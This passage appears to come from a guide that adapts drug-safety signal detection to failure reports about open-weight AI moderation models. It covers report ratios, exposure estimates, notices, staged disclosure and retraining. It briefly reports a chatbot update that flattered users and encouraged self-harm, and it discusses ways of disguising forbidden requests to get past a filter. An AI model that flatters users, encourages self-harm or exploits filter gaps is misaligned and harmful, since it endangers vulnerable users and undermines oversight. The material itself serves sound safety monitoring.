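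An analyst can check for the effect of publicity by calculating the ratio each month and comparing the dates of any jumps with those of news stories, warnings and new releases. For Model X, leaving out the reports that arrived after the story would bring the PRR back to 3.0. Staff should still run the new inputs, since the story may have prompted people to report failures they would otherwise have ignored.

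Publicity about one model can also hide a weakness in another, an effect called masking. Suppose the pool also includes Model Y, with 100 reports, 12 of them about missed self-harm content in Portuguese.

| Reports used for comparison | Share of this failure in Model Y's reports | Share in the comparison reports | PRR for Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other models, before the story | 12% | 5.7% | 2.1 |
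| All other models, after the story | 12% | 7.2% | 1.7 |
| All other models except Model X | 12% | 4.6% | 2.6 |

Model Y passed the PRR test before the story but fails it afterward, although neither Model Y nor the reports about it have changed. The extra reports about Model X make this type of safeguard failure look more common among other models, so Model Y's share of such reports no longer stands out.

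In medicine, masking can delay a discovery by years. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a known cause of rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle, and account for 43% of the rhabdomyolysis reports in VigiBase. In the full database, rhabdomyolysis was not disproportionately reported with the antidepressant venlafaxine until 2010. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the statin reports, the disproportion appeared in 2003.

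Anyone analysing a pool of failure reports should therefore repeat the calculation without the model that has the most reports, but this will not reveal a weakness that all the models share. If every safeguard model in the pool misses indirect expressions of suicidal thoughts in Portuguese, and users report them all at the same rate, every PRR will be close to 1.

### Repeated reports and unusual reporters

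The calculations treat each report as independent evidence, so duplicate reports can create a false pattern. If 20 of Model X's original 30 reports were copies of the other ten, removing the copies would lower its PRR from 3.0 to 1.1.

Some reports repeat each other without being exact duplicates. VigiBase has 886 reports linking docetaxel, a cancer drug, to anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure, when about 101 would be expected. Most arrived in 2018 and 2019, and 95% listed the same seven complaints, including hair loss, anxiety and "injury". Fusaroli and colleagues think they probably came from a single lawsuit. If reports listing all seven are excluded, 67 remain, fewer than the 97 expected. For safeguard models, a researcher with an automated test could produce a similar cluster in one night. An analyst could limit the cluster's influence by counting each combination of reporter and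 weakness once.

Users of different models may also send different kinds of reports. Suppose Model X is popular in Brazil, and 150 of its 200 reports came from services that operate in Portuguese, compared with 450 of the 1,800 reports for the other models. Among the reports from these services, missed self-harm content makes up 30 of 150 for Model X and 90 of 450 for the others. Both shares are 20%, so the PRR is 1.0. In the full pool, missed self-harm content made up three times as large a share of reports for Model X as for the others because three times as large a share of Model X's reports came from Portuguese-language services.

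Fusaroli and colleagues show the same effect with insulin and strokes. The database contains 167 reports of ischaemic stroke with insulin, compared with 114 expected. But people take insulin because they have diabetes, which itself raises the risk of stroke. Among reports that give diabetes as the reason for treatment, 81 involve stroke with insulin, compared with 166 expected.

Dividing the reports into groups can also reveal a problem that doesn't show in the total. Among all reports on the antibiotic ceftriaxone, 297 involve hepatitis, fewer than the 350 expected. Among reports on patients over 85, however, 31 do, when only 13 were expected. Similarly, a safeguard model that is accurate in English but poor in Yoruba could look ordinary overall if nearly all its reports concerned English.

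What a search finds also depends on how broadly failures are coded. Fusaroli and colleagues found nothing unusual when they searched for "respiratory tract infection" in reports on the cancer treatment tisagenlecleucel. There were three reports, compared with two expected. When they added related terms such as pneumonia and sinusitis, there were 109, compared with 83 expected. For another drug, a broad search for nerve damage hid a cluster of reports of a specific, rare kind. An analyst of failure reports may therefore need to search for "missed self-harm content" as a whole and for narrower types within it, but each additional search is another chance for a false alarm.

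Analysing only the serious reports, to avoid trivial ones, can hide a real pattern. When Fusaroli and colleagues did this for pembrolizumab, a cancer drug known to damage the heart, the link to heart damage disappeared from the results. Many reports about cancer patients are serious whatever the drug did, so removing the minor reports changed the comparison. The same problem could arise with reports about a model used mainly on suicide-prevention forums, where any failure is more likely to be serious.

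### Why the ratio is not a risk

A PRR of 3.0 does not mean that Model X misses this content three times as often as other models. Suppose Model X drew 30 reports of missed Portuguese messages about self-harm, and the other models drew 90 in total. If Model X screened a million such messages and the others combined also screened a million, Model X's users reported misses a third as often per message. If Model X screened only 100,000 and the others three million, its users reported misses ten times as often. The PRR is the same in both cases because the two-by-two table counts only reports, not messages screened.

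The ratio also depends on a model's other failures. If Model X's maintainer fixed a bug that had caused 100 of its other reports, the PRR for missed self-harm content would rise from 3.0 to 6.0. A model that is equally bad at everything could have a PRR of 1 for every type of failure.

For drugs, the ratios contain some information about risk. The European Medicines Agency cites research that found they correlate with risks measured in proper studies. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the correlations as moderate to weak and say they apply only to certain kinds of reactions. They advise against using the ratios to compare the safety of drugs, because doctors may report more about one drug than another and the patients taking them may differ.

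Researchers often compare drugs by their RORs anyway. *Cardiovascular Safety Landscape of ADT in Prostate Cancer Treatment* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) ranks hormone treatments for prostate cancer by their RORs for heart problems and suggests that the results could help doctors choose a drug. One of the drugs, nilutamide, had no significant association with heart problems, but it had only 37 cardiovascular reports, compared with 60,817 for leuprolide. The paper acknowledges that the lack of an association for nilutamide may reflect the limits of the database.

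*Exploring the risk of depression and suicide/self-injury in patients receiving GLP-1RAs* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares reports on a class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs taken with and without metformin, another diabetes drug. It reports an ROR of 50.89 for suicide and self-injury and concludes that the combination is linked to a higher risk. But its totals, 104 such reports out of 2,634 with metformin and 475 out of 40,841 without it, would give an ROR of about 3.5. Even this lower ROR would not establish a higher risk, because people who take both drugs are more likely to have diabetes, which the paper also associates with depression.

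A maintainer's marketing department could misuse failure reports in the same way. Whoever runs a pool of reports should therefore publish the four counts with every ratio and state that the ratios cannot be used to rank models.

### Are there enough reports?

*Disproportionality Analysis for Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection in Small Databases or Subsets* (2020) tested how large a database needs to be. The researchers drew random samples of between 250 and 100,000 reports from VigiBase. They shuffled copies of each sample to break every real link between a drug and a reaction, so any remaining pattern had to be a coincidence. In samples of at least 3,000 to 5,000 reports, the shuffled copies had at most about a tenth as many patterns as the originals.

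On this basis, *Disproportionality Analysis for Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection in Small Databases or Subsets* recommends at least 500 reports for a national database and 5,000 for any other. An international pool of failure reports would therefore need 5,000, more than the 2,000 in the example. These minimums come from work on medicines and may not suit software exactly. They also protect only against false alarms. The researchers did not measure how many real problems a small database would miss, but they expected it to miss many.

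Today's collections of AI incident reports cover far fewer incidents than their report counts suggest. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) puts the AI Incident Database at just over 3,000 reports, and the later count of 5,300 reports covered only 1,200 separate incidents. Those incidents involve all kinds of AI. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), Tesla has the most incidents of any company in the database, with 39, and OpenAI has 20. No public source has collected even a few hundred structured reports about safeguard models.

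The reports would also have to be comparable. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists a common taxonomy and reporting system as requirements for analysing incidents in bulk. Even with a common taxonomy, reports on safeguard models may not be comparable, because deployers who write their own policies may mean different things by "self-harm". An analyst could group reports by similar policies, but each group would then be smaller. If 2,000 reports covered 20 models and 60 types of failure, there would be fewer than two reports per combination of model and failure type on average, even before grouping by policy.

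Suppose one of those combinations has three reports. Model Z, a small model, has 20 reports in the pool, and three of them concern missed threats in Polish. The other models have 47 such reports among 1,980, so at the same rate Model Z would have about 0.5.

| Measure | Result for Model Z | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | 6.3, with a chi-square of about 8 | Yes |
| ROR | 7.3 (95% interval 2.1 to 25.6) | Yes |
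| IC | 1.81, with an IC025 of −0.26 | No |

The measures give different results for Model Z, but a change of one case would make them agree. It would pass every test if a fourth case arrived, and fail every test if two of the three reports came from the same incident, which would leave only two cases. Staff would learn more by running the three inputs, which would take about an hour and a half.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

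Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of reported AI incidents mixes together how willing people are to report, how much they use the system, and how often use causes harm. They estimate total harm and total exposure separately for two periods and compare how fast each has grown, rather than comparing shares of reports.

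The analyst begins with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and over what period. For a safeguard model, the question might be "How many Portuguese messages that break the self-harm policy does the model miss per quarter?" The exposure is the number of messages that break the policy, not all the messages the model screens. If the analyst used all screened messages, a rise in the share of users in distress would look like a decline in the model's accuracy. For false blocks, the exposure would be the number of messages that the policy allows.

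The quality of the evidence determines how much confidence the result deserves. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source. Without one, analysts can combine partial sources, and if there are none, they can ask experts for a plausible range. If the experts cannot agree, or the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom, analysts should not give an estimate.

The comparison leads to one of four categories. Suppose that in the first quarter a model receives 10,000 Portuguese messages that break the policy and misses 3,000 of them, or 30%. The table shows what the second quarter might look like in each category.

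| Category | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Second quarter | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Up | Up | 8,000 missed of 20,000 (40%) | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Up | Down | 6,000 missed of 40,000 (15%) | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Down | Up | 2,500 missed of 5,000 (50%) | Targeted measures |
| Receding | Down | Down | 1,000 missed of 5,000 (20%) | Continue as before |

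The number of misses doubles in the "mitigating" row although the model has improved, and falls in the "concentrating" row although the model has become worse. A count of reports would probably give the wrong direction of change in both cases. A fifth category, "unclassifiable", covers trends that are too uncertain or too flat to classify.

Mengesha and colleagues tested the method on conversations in which American users told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, which might suggest a sixfold increase. The OECD's monitor found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, only one individual case remained from the first year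 and three from the second.

Mengesha and colleagues based their main estimate on other sources. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published how often its models responded badly in difficult conversations of this kind. The researchers applied both figures to all chatbots and combined them with estimates of the number of American users.

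| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The result is "mitigating". After allowing for errors in the estimates, they gave that category a probability of 58.6%, with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

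The finding depends heavily on OpenAI's account of its own models. The harmful share fell because OpenAI reported better responses from August 2025 onwards, and the calculation assumes that every other chatbot improved equally. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption could hide differences between products, including companion chatbots popular with teenagers. They calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's percentages, so the harm and exposure estimates are not independent. If the 0.15% is wrong by the same proportion in both years, both totals will be wrong but the trend will still be correct.

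The method's main advantage is that it can show the right trend even when most misses go unreported. If users report 1% of misses in each of two quarters, reports will rise or fall in proportion to misses. A news story between the two quarters would break the assumption that the reporting rate stays constant, as it did for Model X's PRR.

The method works less well when people cause harm on purpose. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. Many people who post disallowed content also try to avoid detection, so a deployer would need to sample its messages to learn how many broke the policy. Because the method compares only two periods, it can also miss a sudden rise that reverses within one of them.

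### Testing downloads as a measure of exposure

The download count is the easiest usage figure to obtain for an open-weight model, but it does not meet most of the requirements for a good measure of exposure. Such a measure should rise and fall with the number of relevant messages, count the same thing every month, include copies of the model and distinguish between versions.

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts requests for particular "query files" to avoid counting a model with several files more than once. It counts these requests on its own servers and receives no information from the user's computer about what happens after the download. An automated test that downloads the model again every night adds 365 to the count in a year.

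Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* confirms that the download figures include repeated downloads by the same user. Organisations on its Enterprise Plus plan can buy data on unique downloaders. That data would remove some of the repetition but would not show how many messages anyone screened.

The counter can also miss downloads, because a program that fetches only the weights may never request the query file, according to a reply in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum. For models in GGUF, a format often used for compressed copies, downloading every file can add too many downloads to the count. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user who recorded the counts daily found that the cumulative total sometimes fell, which should be impossible.

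Even a perfect counter could mislead. Suppose Model V runs on a few large platforms, while Model W is popular with students and in automated tests:

| | Model V | Model W |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads in a month | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Messages screened | 20 million | 4 million |
| Failure reports | 200 | 80 |
| Reports per 1,000 downloads | 40 | 1.6 |
| Reports per million messages | 10 | 20 |

Model V has 25 times Model W's reporting rate per download, but half its rate per message. Only the per-message rate uses a sensible denominator, but neither is a failure rate because both leave out failures that nobody reported.

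Download counts might still give rough evidence of a trend in one model's use if the kinds of people who download it stay the same. A new release breaks that condition, because existing users download it to replace the old version, which raises the count without any increase in use. If experts could say only that 5,000 downloads meant between a million and a billion messages, the analyst should follow Mengesha and colleagues' rule and give no estimate.

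The message totals that registered deployers could supply would be a better denominator. If the maintainer calculates rates for those deployers alone, the reports and the message totals will at least come from the same services.

### When a single report or a test set is better

In 2009, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre identified a possible link between montelukast, an asthma drug, and photosensitivity, an abnormal reaction to sunlight. The link has never stood out in the statistics. By the end of 2024, VigiBase had 31 reports, compared with 37 expected. The evidence came from the content of the first 16 cases, reported in eight countries. In 15 of them, montelukast was the only suspected drug. Four patients recovered after they stopped taking it, and two of them had the reaction again when they resumed.

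The European Medicines Agency also recommends a list of "designated medical events", which are reactions that are usually caused by drugs or are too important to miss. Staff should look at every report of one, whatever the ratios are. The short list of priority subjects proposed earlier for safeguard models would serve the same purpose.

One reproducible report is even stronger evidence when the product is software. If staff run the Brazilian message through the same file and get the same wrong label, they have confirmed the failure, even if the PRR is only 0.8. Staff also do not need statistics when they can read every report. The European Medicines Agency recommends summary statistics for databases that receive too many reports for individual review, and the notes for Drug Safety Matters, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's podcast, refer to a guidebook on small datasets that covers qualitative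 methods and manual review.

A test set is the better tool for finding out whether Model X is worse than its competitors. Portuguese speakers could write 200 messages that indirectly express a wish to die and 200 harmless messages that use similar words. Every model would judge the same 400 messages under the same policy. If Model X caught 110 of the first 200 and another model caught 170, the difference would be much too large to be chance. Publicity, customers' languages and willingness to report would not affect the result. The test would measure performance only on messages like those in the set, so it could not replace a random sample of real ones.

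Nobody can write such a set for every combination of language, category and number format. With 20 languages, 14 categories and four formats, there would be 1,120 combinations, and 400 messages for each would come to 448,000. With a large pool of reports, disproportionality analysis could help people decide which sets to write first. Model X's PRR of 3.0 would be a good reason to start with the Portuguese set, even if the test then showed that Model X was no worse than the others.

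## Acting on a confirmed failure

ExampleGuard's staff have confirmed that the model often misses indirect expressions of suicidal thoughts in Portuguese, and the maintainer now has to decide what to do. Drug regulators and companies can add warnings to the label, add contraindications (circumstances in which doctors should not use the drug), send letters to health professionals, leave the decision to the patient or, in the most serious cases, withdraw the drug (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016, *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*). The table lists a maintainer's options from mildest to strongest.

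| Action | Drug counterpart | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the model card | New warning on the label | After every confirmed weakness |
| Publish a notice | Letter to health professionals | When current deployers need to act soon |
| Recommend a different policy or threshold | Changed dose or restricted use | When tests show that the change prevents more harm than it causes |
| Recommend a second check | Monitoring patients, for example with blood tests | When misses are dangerous and another method can catch them |
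| Release a new version | Safer formulation | When the fault is in the weights and training can correct it |
| Withdraw the model | Withdrawal from the market | When the model is worse than having no filter |

Amending the model card takes little work. The new text should be specific, for example "release 1.2 missed 11 of 20 indirect messages about suicide in Brazilian Portuguese". New deployers may read it before they choose a model. But the Brazilian forum installed ExampleGuard weeks ago and has little reason to read the card again, so serious failures also need a notice.

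Lowering the threshold would be a poor remedy for most deployers. A threshold of 0.15 would catch the student's message, but a forum with 200 allowed Portuguese messages a day would get about 38 false alerts, up from two. Moderators who only read the alerts might accept that, but operators of a service that blocks messages automatically could not.

Adding a second check on an English translation looks better, because the model caught most of the test messages when they were translated. The forum could run the model on both the original and the translation, and alert a moderator if either score passes the threshold. This would produce more false alerts, and an outside translation service would see private messages. The forum's code also has to handle a failed translation safely. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks*, studied applications that rely on AI models for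 quick decisions and traced 77 vulnerabilities to code that carried on unsafely when the model returned an error or was unavailable.

Only a new version can remove the weakness from the weights. It takes longer, may introduce other faults, and requires deployers to recheck their thresholds because the scores may have changed.

Withdrawing the model would be excessive here, since ExampleGuard still works well for English-language forums. It would be reasonable if the files contained malicious code or a conversion error had swapped the two labels. *US postmarketed drug removals* distinguishes drugs that the FDA withdraws from those that manufacturers discontinue, sometimes for purely commercial reasons. A maintainer that removes a model should also say why, or deployers will not know whether their copies are dangerous or just old. It should leave the model's page online with a warning, because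 people who already have the weights may look there for advice.

### How long drug withdrawals took

Onakpoya and colleagues found 462 medicines withdrawn because of adverse reactions by searching regulators' records and the medical literature. The median time from the first published report of the reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and the middle half of the delays ranged from one to 15 years. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years. The real improvement may be smaller, because the data end in 2013 and a drug launched in 2005 could not yet have had a 15-year delay.

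Regulators and companies took about as long to withdraw a drug when a reaction came to light soon after launch as when it came to light late. A maintainer should therefore set a deadline for deciding what to do, as well as one for finishing the investigation.

The evidence behind these decisions was often weak. For 330 of the 462 products (71%), the best evidence available before withdrawal was case reports or studies of similar strength. Only 33 had a randomised trial or a systematic review. Reliance on case reports has declined from 85% of the withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% of those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the latter group contains only 26. The study covers only withdrawn medicines, so it cannot show how often case reports raised suspicions about drugs that later proved safe.

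For a safeguard model, one reproduced failure is enough to justify action, but staff still need to test the model on similar messages to choose the right remedy.

Countries also acted inconsistently. Only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* examines drugs that some countries had withdrawn but others still listed as essential. Even so, a country that withdraws a medicine can stop pharmacies from selling it, whereas a maintainer has no such control over published weights.

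### Why nobody can recall the weights

In April 2025, outside testers found that an updated version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month, whose release OpenAI could not have reversed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's statement that nobody can roll back all existing copies of a model once the public can download it.

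Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, measured what happens after a public warning. They started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had flagged, mostly for files that could run hidden code or for concealed behaviour. They then searched for these models in other people's projects:

| Where the flagged models appeared | Number |
|---|---|
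| Flagged models named in public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) |
| GitHub projects naming at least one | 5,040 |
| Applications on Hugging Face using at least one | 1,239 |
| Models fine-tuned from a flagged model | 419 |
| Fine-tuned models that the scanner had also flagged | 43 |

One of the flagged models, a text sentiment classifier, appeared in 449 GitHub projects and had 24 fine-tuned descendants, only four of which had switched to a safer file format. The warning was on the original model's page, where people using a descendant might never see it.

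These figures do not show how many people were at risk. A project can name a model without running it, and the flagged model that appeared most often was one programmers use to test software. The scanner had not checked most of the sentiment model's descendants, so more of them may have the flaw.

Wrong labels can spread in a similar way. A compressed copy will usually keep the original's weaknesses, since it is meant to behave like the original. Fine-tuning is less predictable, but O'Brien and colleagues quote research by Jain and others, who found that it rarely alters a model's underlying abilities. If a games company trains ExampleGuard further on English chat, the resulting model will probably be just as weak in Portuguese, and the company may not know that ExampleGuard's maintainer has since released a fix. The fix does not automatically carry over to the company's model or to other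 copies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a safety evaluation applies to one artifact, and that nobody has to repeat it for derived models.

### Fleets and copied tools

The response to a product's failure depends heavily on whether someone can stop its use. After a fatal crash in 2018, Uber immediately suspended all its self-driving operations. It could do so because it controlled the cars, and regulators knew whom to call. By contrast, people had copied deepfake tools thousands of times on GitHub before any authority could intervene.

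Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering March 2017 to September 2025. They adjusted the monthly counts for media attention and tool availability. The adjusted level rose abruptly in March 2022 and stayed high for all 43 remaining months. For self-driving cars, the same database showed peaks after serious crashes, followed by recoveries.

The finding that deepfake incidents remained high is better supported than the explanation for it. Abraham and colleagues estimated the tools' availability from the number of people who had bookmarked eight GitHub projects, which is a poor measure of use. They also changed the recent period's classification from "endemic and mitigated", the result under their standard rules, to "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had reduced the risk structurally.

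The study did find a large drop in incidents after TikTok introduced a deepfake policy in August 2020, but no clear benefit from later international agreements and laws. It concludes that measures work when they reach a platform that many people have to use. The TikTok result is weak evidence for this, because incidents were still rare in 2020 and a few cases could have changed the trend. The idea is still useful for safeguard models, because a maintainer cannot contact every user but can contact hosting sites, companies that run the model for customers, and the people who publish popular compressed copies.

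Deployers also differ from people who use deepfakes for fraud, who have no wish to replace a tool that works. The Brazilian forum wants a filter that catches messages like the student's, and most deployers would probably install a better version if they knew about it and the change was easy.

### Reaching deployers

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes that coordination centres send out reports of AI flaws through tagged subscriptions. Meta, for example, could subscribe to the tag "Llama 3.3". A forum could similarly subscribe to "ExampleGuard-4B" or "Portuguese". A maintainer could build its own mailing list by asking for an email address before a download, but some people would then get the model from a copy elsewhere.

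Hosting sites already have some of the necessary tools. According to Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist*, a maintainer can name a newer model in the old model's card, and the site shows a banner on the old page. Visitors to the page see the banner, but a server that loads the model every night from its own disk never displays it. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that people who publish a compressed or fine-tuned version can name the base model, which lets users search for its descendants. ExampleGuard's maintainer could use this search to post a notice on each descendant's page.

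The search misses any copy whose publisher left out the base model or named the wrong one. Casper and colleagues describe methods that infer a model's ancestry from its weights, but covering all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and the methods do not yet handle models made by merging several others.

A machine-readable notice could reach deployers who never visit these pages. The maintainer would publish a file that other software can read, such as this one for the Brazilian case:

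| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Affected files | Hashes of ExampleGuard-4B release 1.2 and of each known compressed copy |
| Weakness | Misses indirect expressions of suicidal thoughts in Brazilian Portuguese |
| Evidence | Original weights missed 11 of 20 test messages; a four-bit copy missed 14 |
| Seriousness | Serious |
| Temporary measure | Also check an English translation, and do not rely on the model alone for suicide alerts |
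| Fixed in | No fix yet |
| Next update | November 20, 2026 |

The deployer's software would download all the notices once a day and compare their hashes with the hash of its own model file. Since the comparison takes place on the deployer's computer, nobody else learns which model the service runs. A copy that the maintainer doesn't know about will have a different hash, so the software should also look up the base model named in the copy's documentation.

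Experience with medicines suggests that sending a notice is not enough. *How direct healthcare professional communications are operationalised by general practitioners* (Ryan, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 31 European safety letters. Researchers had assessed 103 intended results, such as a drop in prescribing or better knowledge of a risk. The letters had a strong effect on 29% of these results and little or no effect on 23%.

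Ryan and colleagues also surveyed Irish doctors and pharmacists. Among those who had received such letters and acted on them, 17% of general practitioners and 42% of pharmacists said they had acted on every one. Only about 6% of the country's general practitioners answered, and they were probably more interested in drug safety than most. About nine in ten respondents in both professions wanted alerts in the patient's electronic record at the moment of prescribing. This preference supports showing a warning in the moderation tool whenever the software loads an affected file, though it doesn't prove that alerts work.

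Maintainers may also need to repeat a notice. *Changes in the consumption of immediate-release fentanyl between 2018 and 2022*, a study of one Spanish province, found that a first alert about the painkiller had a limited effect over the following year. Consumption changed immediately and substantially only when the authorities introduced stricter measures.

A warning can also reduce the use of a helpful product. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* found that doctors in the US veterans' health system prescribed less varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, after FDA warnings and a labelling change. The drop may have harmed public health, although the researchers could not separate the FDA's influence from the health system's own guidance. If the Brazilian forum switched ExampleGuard off after reading a notice, it would lose the alerts the model does provide. A notice should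 therefore list what still works and what deployers can do in the meantime.

*Improving patient safety through medicine risk communication* notes that no standard system regularly checks whether drug warnings have their intended effect. A month after each notice, a maintainer could ask registered deployers which version they are running and whether they have followed the advice.

### When to publish a weakness

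News that a safeguard model misses threats in Polish helps the model's users, but it also helps people who want to post such threats. Drug warnings rarely carry this risk, since news that a drug damages the liver helps patients and gives almost nobody a way to cause harm.

Those who favour early publication argue that deployers can protect users only from weaknesses they know about. With open weights, determined attackers can also test the model on their own computers without anyone noticing, so they may have found the weakness already. Those who favour delay reply that most people who post threats don't run such tests, but could learn of the weakness from a public description. A delay also gives deployers time to install a fix.

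Much depends on whether the person who writes the missed message benefits from the miss. The Brazilian student was not trying to get past a filter, and few people in distress would use a notice for that purpose. ExampleGuard's maintainer can therefore publish that weakness at once. For threats, fraud and extremist propaganda, the sender does benefit, and there is a better case for releasing information in stages:

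1. The maintainer privately tells the people who publish affected copies, and the maintainers of related models.
2. Registered deployers receive the category, language and a temporary measure, without example messages.
3. The public receives the same information when a fix is ready, or after a fixed limit such as 90 days.
4. Researchers can ask for the test messages once most registered deployers have updated.

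Computer security specialists have developed this approach, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, over three decades. Longpre and colleagues note that it becomes harder when one flaw affects several AI systems. If five safeguard models share a base model, the first maintainer to publish the flaw also exposes the other four. Vultron is a formal protocol for coordinating several companies in such cases.

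Staged disclosure has limits even when everyone cooperates. Anyone can register as a deployer, including an attacker. Publishing the fix also gives clues to the weakness, because people can compare the new version with the old one. Attackers can then use those clues against old copies, which will remain in use for months or years.

If no fix exists when the time limit expires, the maintainer should still publish the category of failure and the temporary measure, but keep the example messages private. Advising forums to have a person review reports of threats in Polish helps them far more than it helps an attacker. But if a model misses nearly everything in one language, naming the language is enough to let people exploit the failure. The maintainer must then either warn everyone or warn a limited group that may leak the news. Warning everyone is usually better if deployers can send messages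 in that language to human moderators.

### Checking a repair

Suppose ExampleGuard's maintainer trains release 1.3 and compares it with release 1.2, using the original weights of both. The results are invented:

| Test | Release 1.2 | Release 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the reported message (flagged at 0.50 or above) | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| 200 new indirect messages about suicide in Portuguese | 104 missed | 18 missed |
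| 1,000 allowed messages in Portuguese | 10 flagged | 18 flagged |
| 5,000 older test messages in all languages | 240 errors | 236 errors |

The first test shows only that the model now catches one message, which it may have memorised if that message was in its training data. The 200 related messages must therefore be ones the training team has never seen. Misses on these messages fall from 52% to 9%, which is a real improvement.

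The increase in false blocks needs more investigation. Suppose the two releases disagree on 16 of the 1,000 allowed messages, and release 1.3 is wrong on 12 of them. If the releases were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. Testing several thousand more allowed messages would show more clearly whether release 1.3 is worse. Staff should also break down the 5,000 older tests by language and category, because results could improve slightly overall but get much worse in Polish. Anyone who publishes a compressed copy needs to repeat the tests on that copy.

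*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six updates that the company Sangfor made to a safeguard model in commercial use. Three dealt with ways of disguising forbidden requests, and three with subjects the model had not learned to recognise, such as helping people gamble.

For each update, staff confirm the failure and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. AI models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. When the subject is new, the harmless examples cover that same subject, so that the model learns, for example, to flag advice on how to gamble but not advice on how to stop. The system keeps every example that the current model classifies wrongly or with low confidence, and some of the easier ones. It then trains a fresh model on these examples and those from earlier updates.

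The new model goes into service only if its F1 score is at least 95% on the new failure and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier one. If the score on the new failure is below 90%, the system writes more examples. If the model falls short in any other way, the system gives it an extra round of training. After two unsuccessful attempts, people take over.

| Failure | F1 before its update | F1 after its update | F1 in the final version |
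|---|---|---|---|
| First type of disguise | 72.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| False claims about territory | 24.6% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| False claims that could cause physical harm | 70.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Help with gambling | 60.0% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Second type of disguise | 87.3% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Third type of disguise | 68.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

An update took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. The final model's scores on six general tests differed from the original's by −0.2 to +3.0 points, so the repairs did little lasting damage to general performance. Sangfor built the main test sets from its own customers' traffic, but the final model also scored 92% to 97% on separate tests based on published attacks.

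The release rule has two gaps. It compares each version only with the one before, so a score could fall by almost five points at every update without breaking the rule. It also doesn't cover the general tests, and the score on one of these fell by four points after the gambling update before recovering. A maintainer should close both gaps by comparing each new version with the best earlier result on every test.

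Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new types of failure. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the AI models could not write well enough to produce good examples. A maintainer repairing a weakness in Yoruba might have the same problem and need Yoruba speakers to write the examples. People also have to confirm every failure before training begins, partly to stop outsiders from corrupting the model with false examples. An open-weight maintainer that accepts public reports would need the same protection.

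Sangfor's main advantage is that it can watch live traffic and deploy each new version itself. ExampleGuard's maintainer could copy the training process but would still have to persuade deployers to install the result.

### Reports that close without a repair

Li and colleagues studied what developers did after someone reported a vulnerability. They examined 523 applications built on a new type of AI model that returns a decision and a probability instead of text. Developers use these models to screen content and approve actions, so the applications resemble services that run safeguard models. The researchers found 1,359 vulnerabilities between September 15 and November 26, 2026.

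| Result | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| No response from the developers | 149 |
| A response, but no sign of corrective work | 121 |
| Corrective work, but the vulnerability remained exploitable | 198 |
| Exploitable only in applications with unsafe settings | 136 |
| Reported methods of exploitation blocked | 755 |

The 468 vulnerabilities in the first three groups (34.4%) had no effective resolution. If the cases that depend on settings also count as unresolved, the share rises to 44.4%. Some developers had only a few weeks to respond, so these figures may improve. Most of the faults were in the applications' code, and correcting code is usually easier than retraining a model.

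Developers sometimes closed a report without repairing the fault. They closed 43 of the 121 reports that had received a response but no verified repair. The developers of one application described the problem in the documentation and left the code unchanged. Developers of safeguard models could similarly amend the model card instead of fixing the model.

Some developers left a weakness in place because they feared false blocks. One application treated a model's confidence that a claim was unsupported as evidence for the claim. Its developer postponed a stricter rule because it would "trade tonight's false blocks for a new, unmeasured set of them". The caution was reasonable, but the developer should have measured the stricter rule's false blocks and set a date for deciding whether to adopt it.

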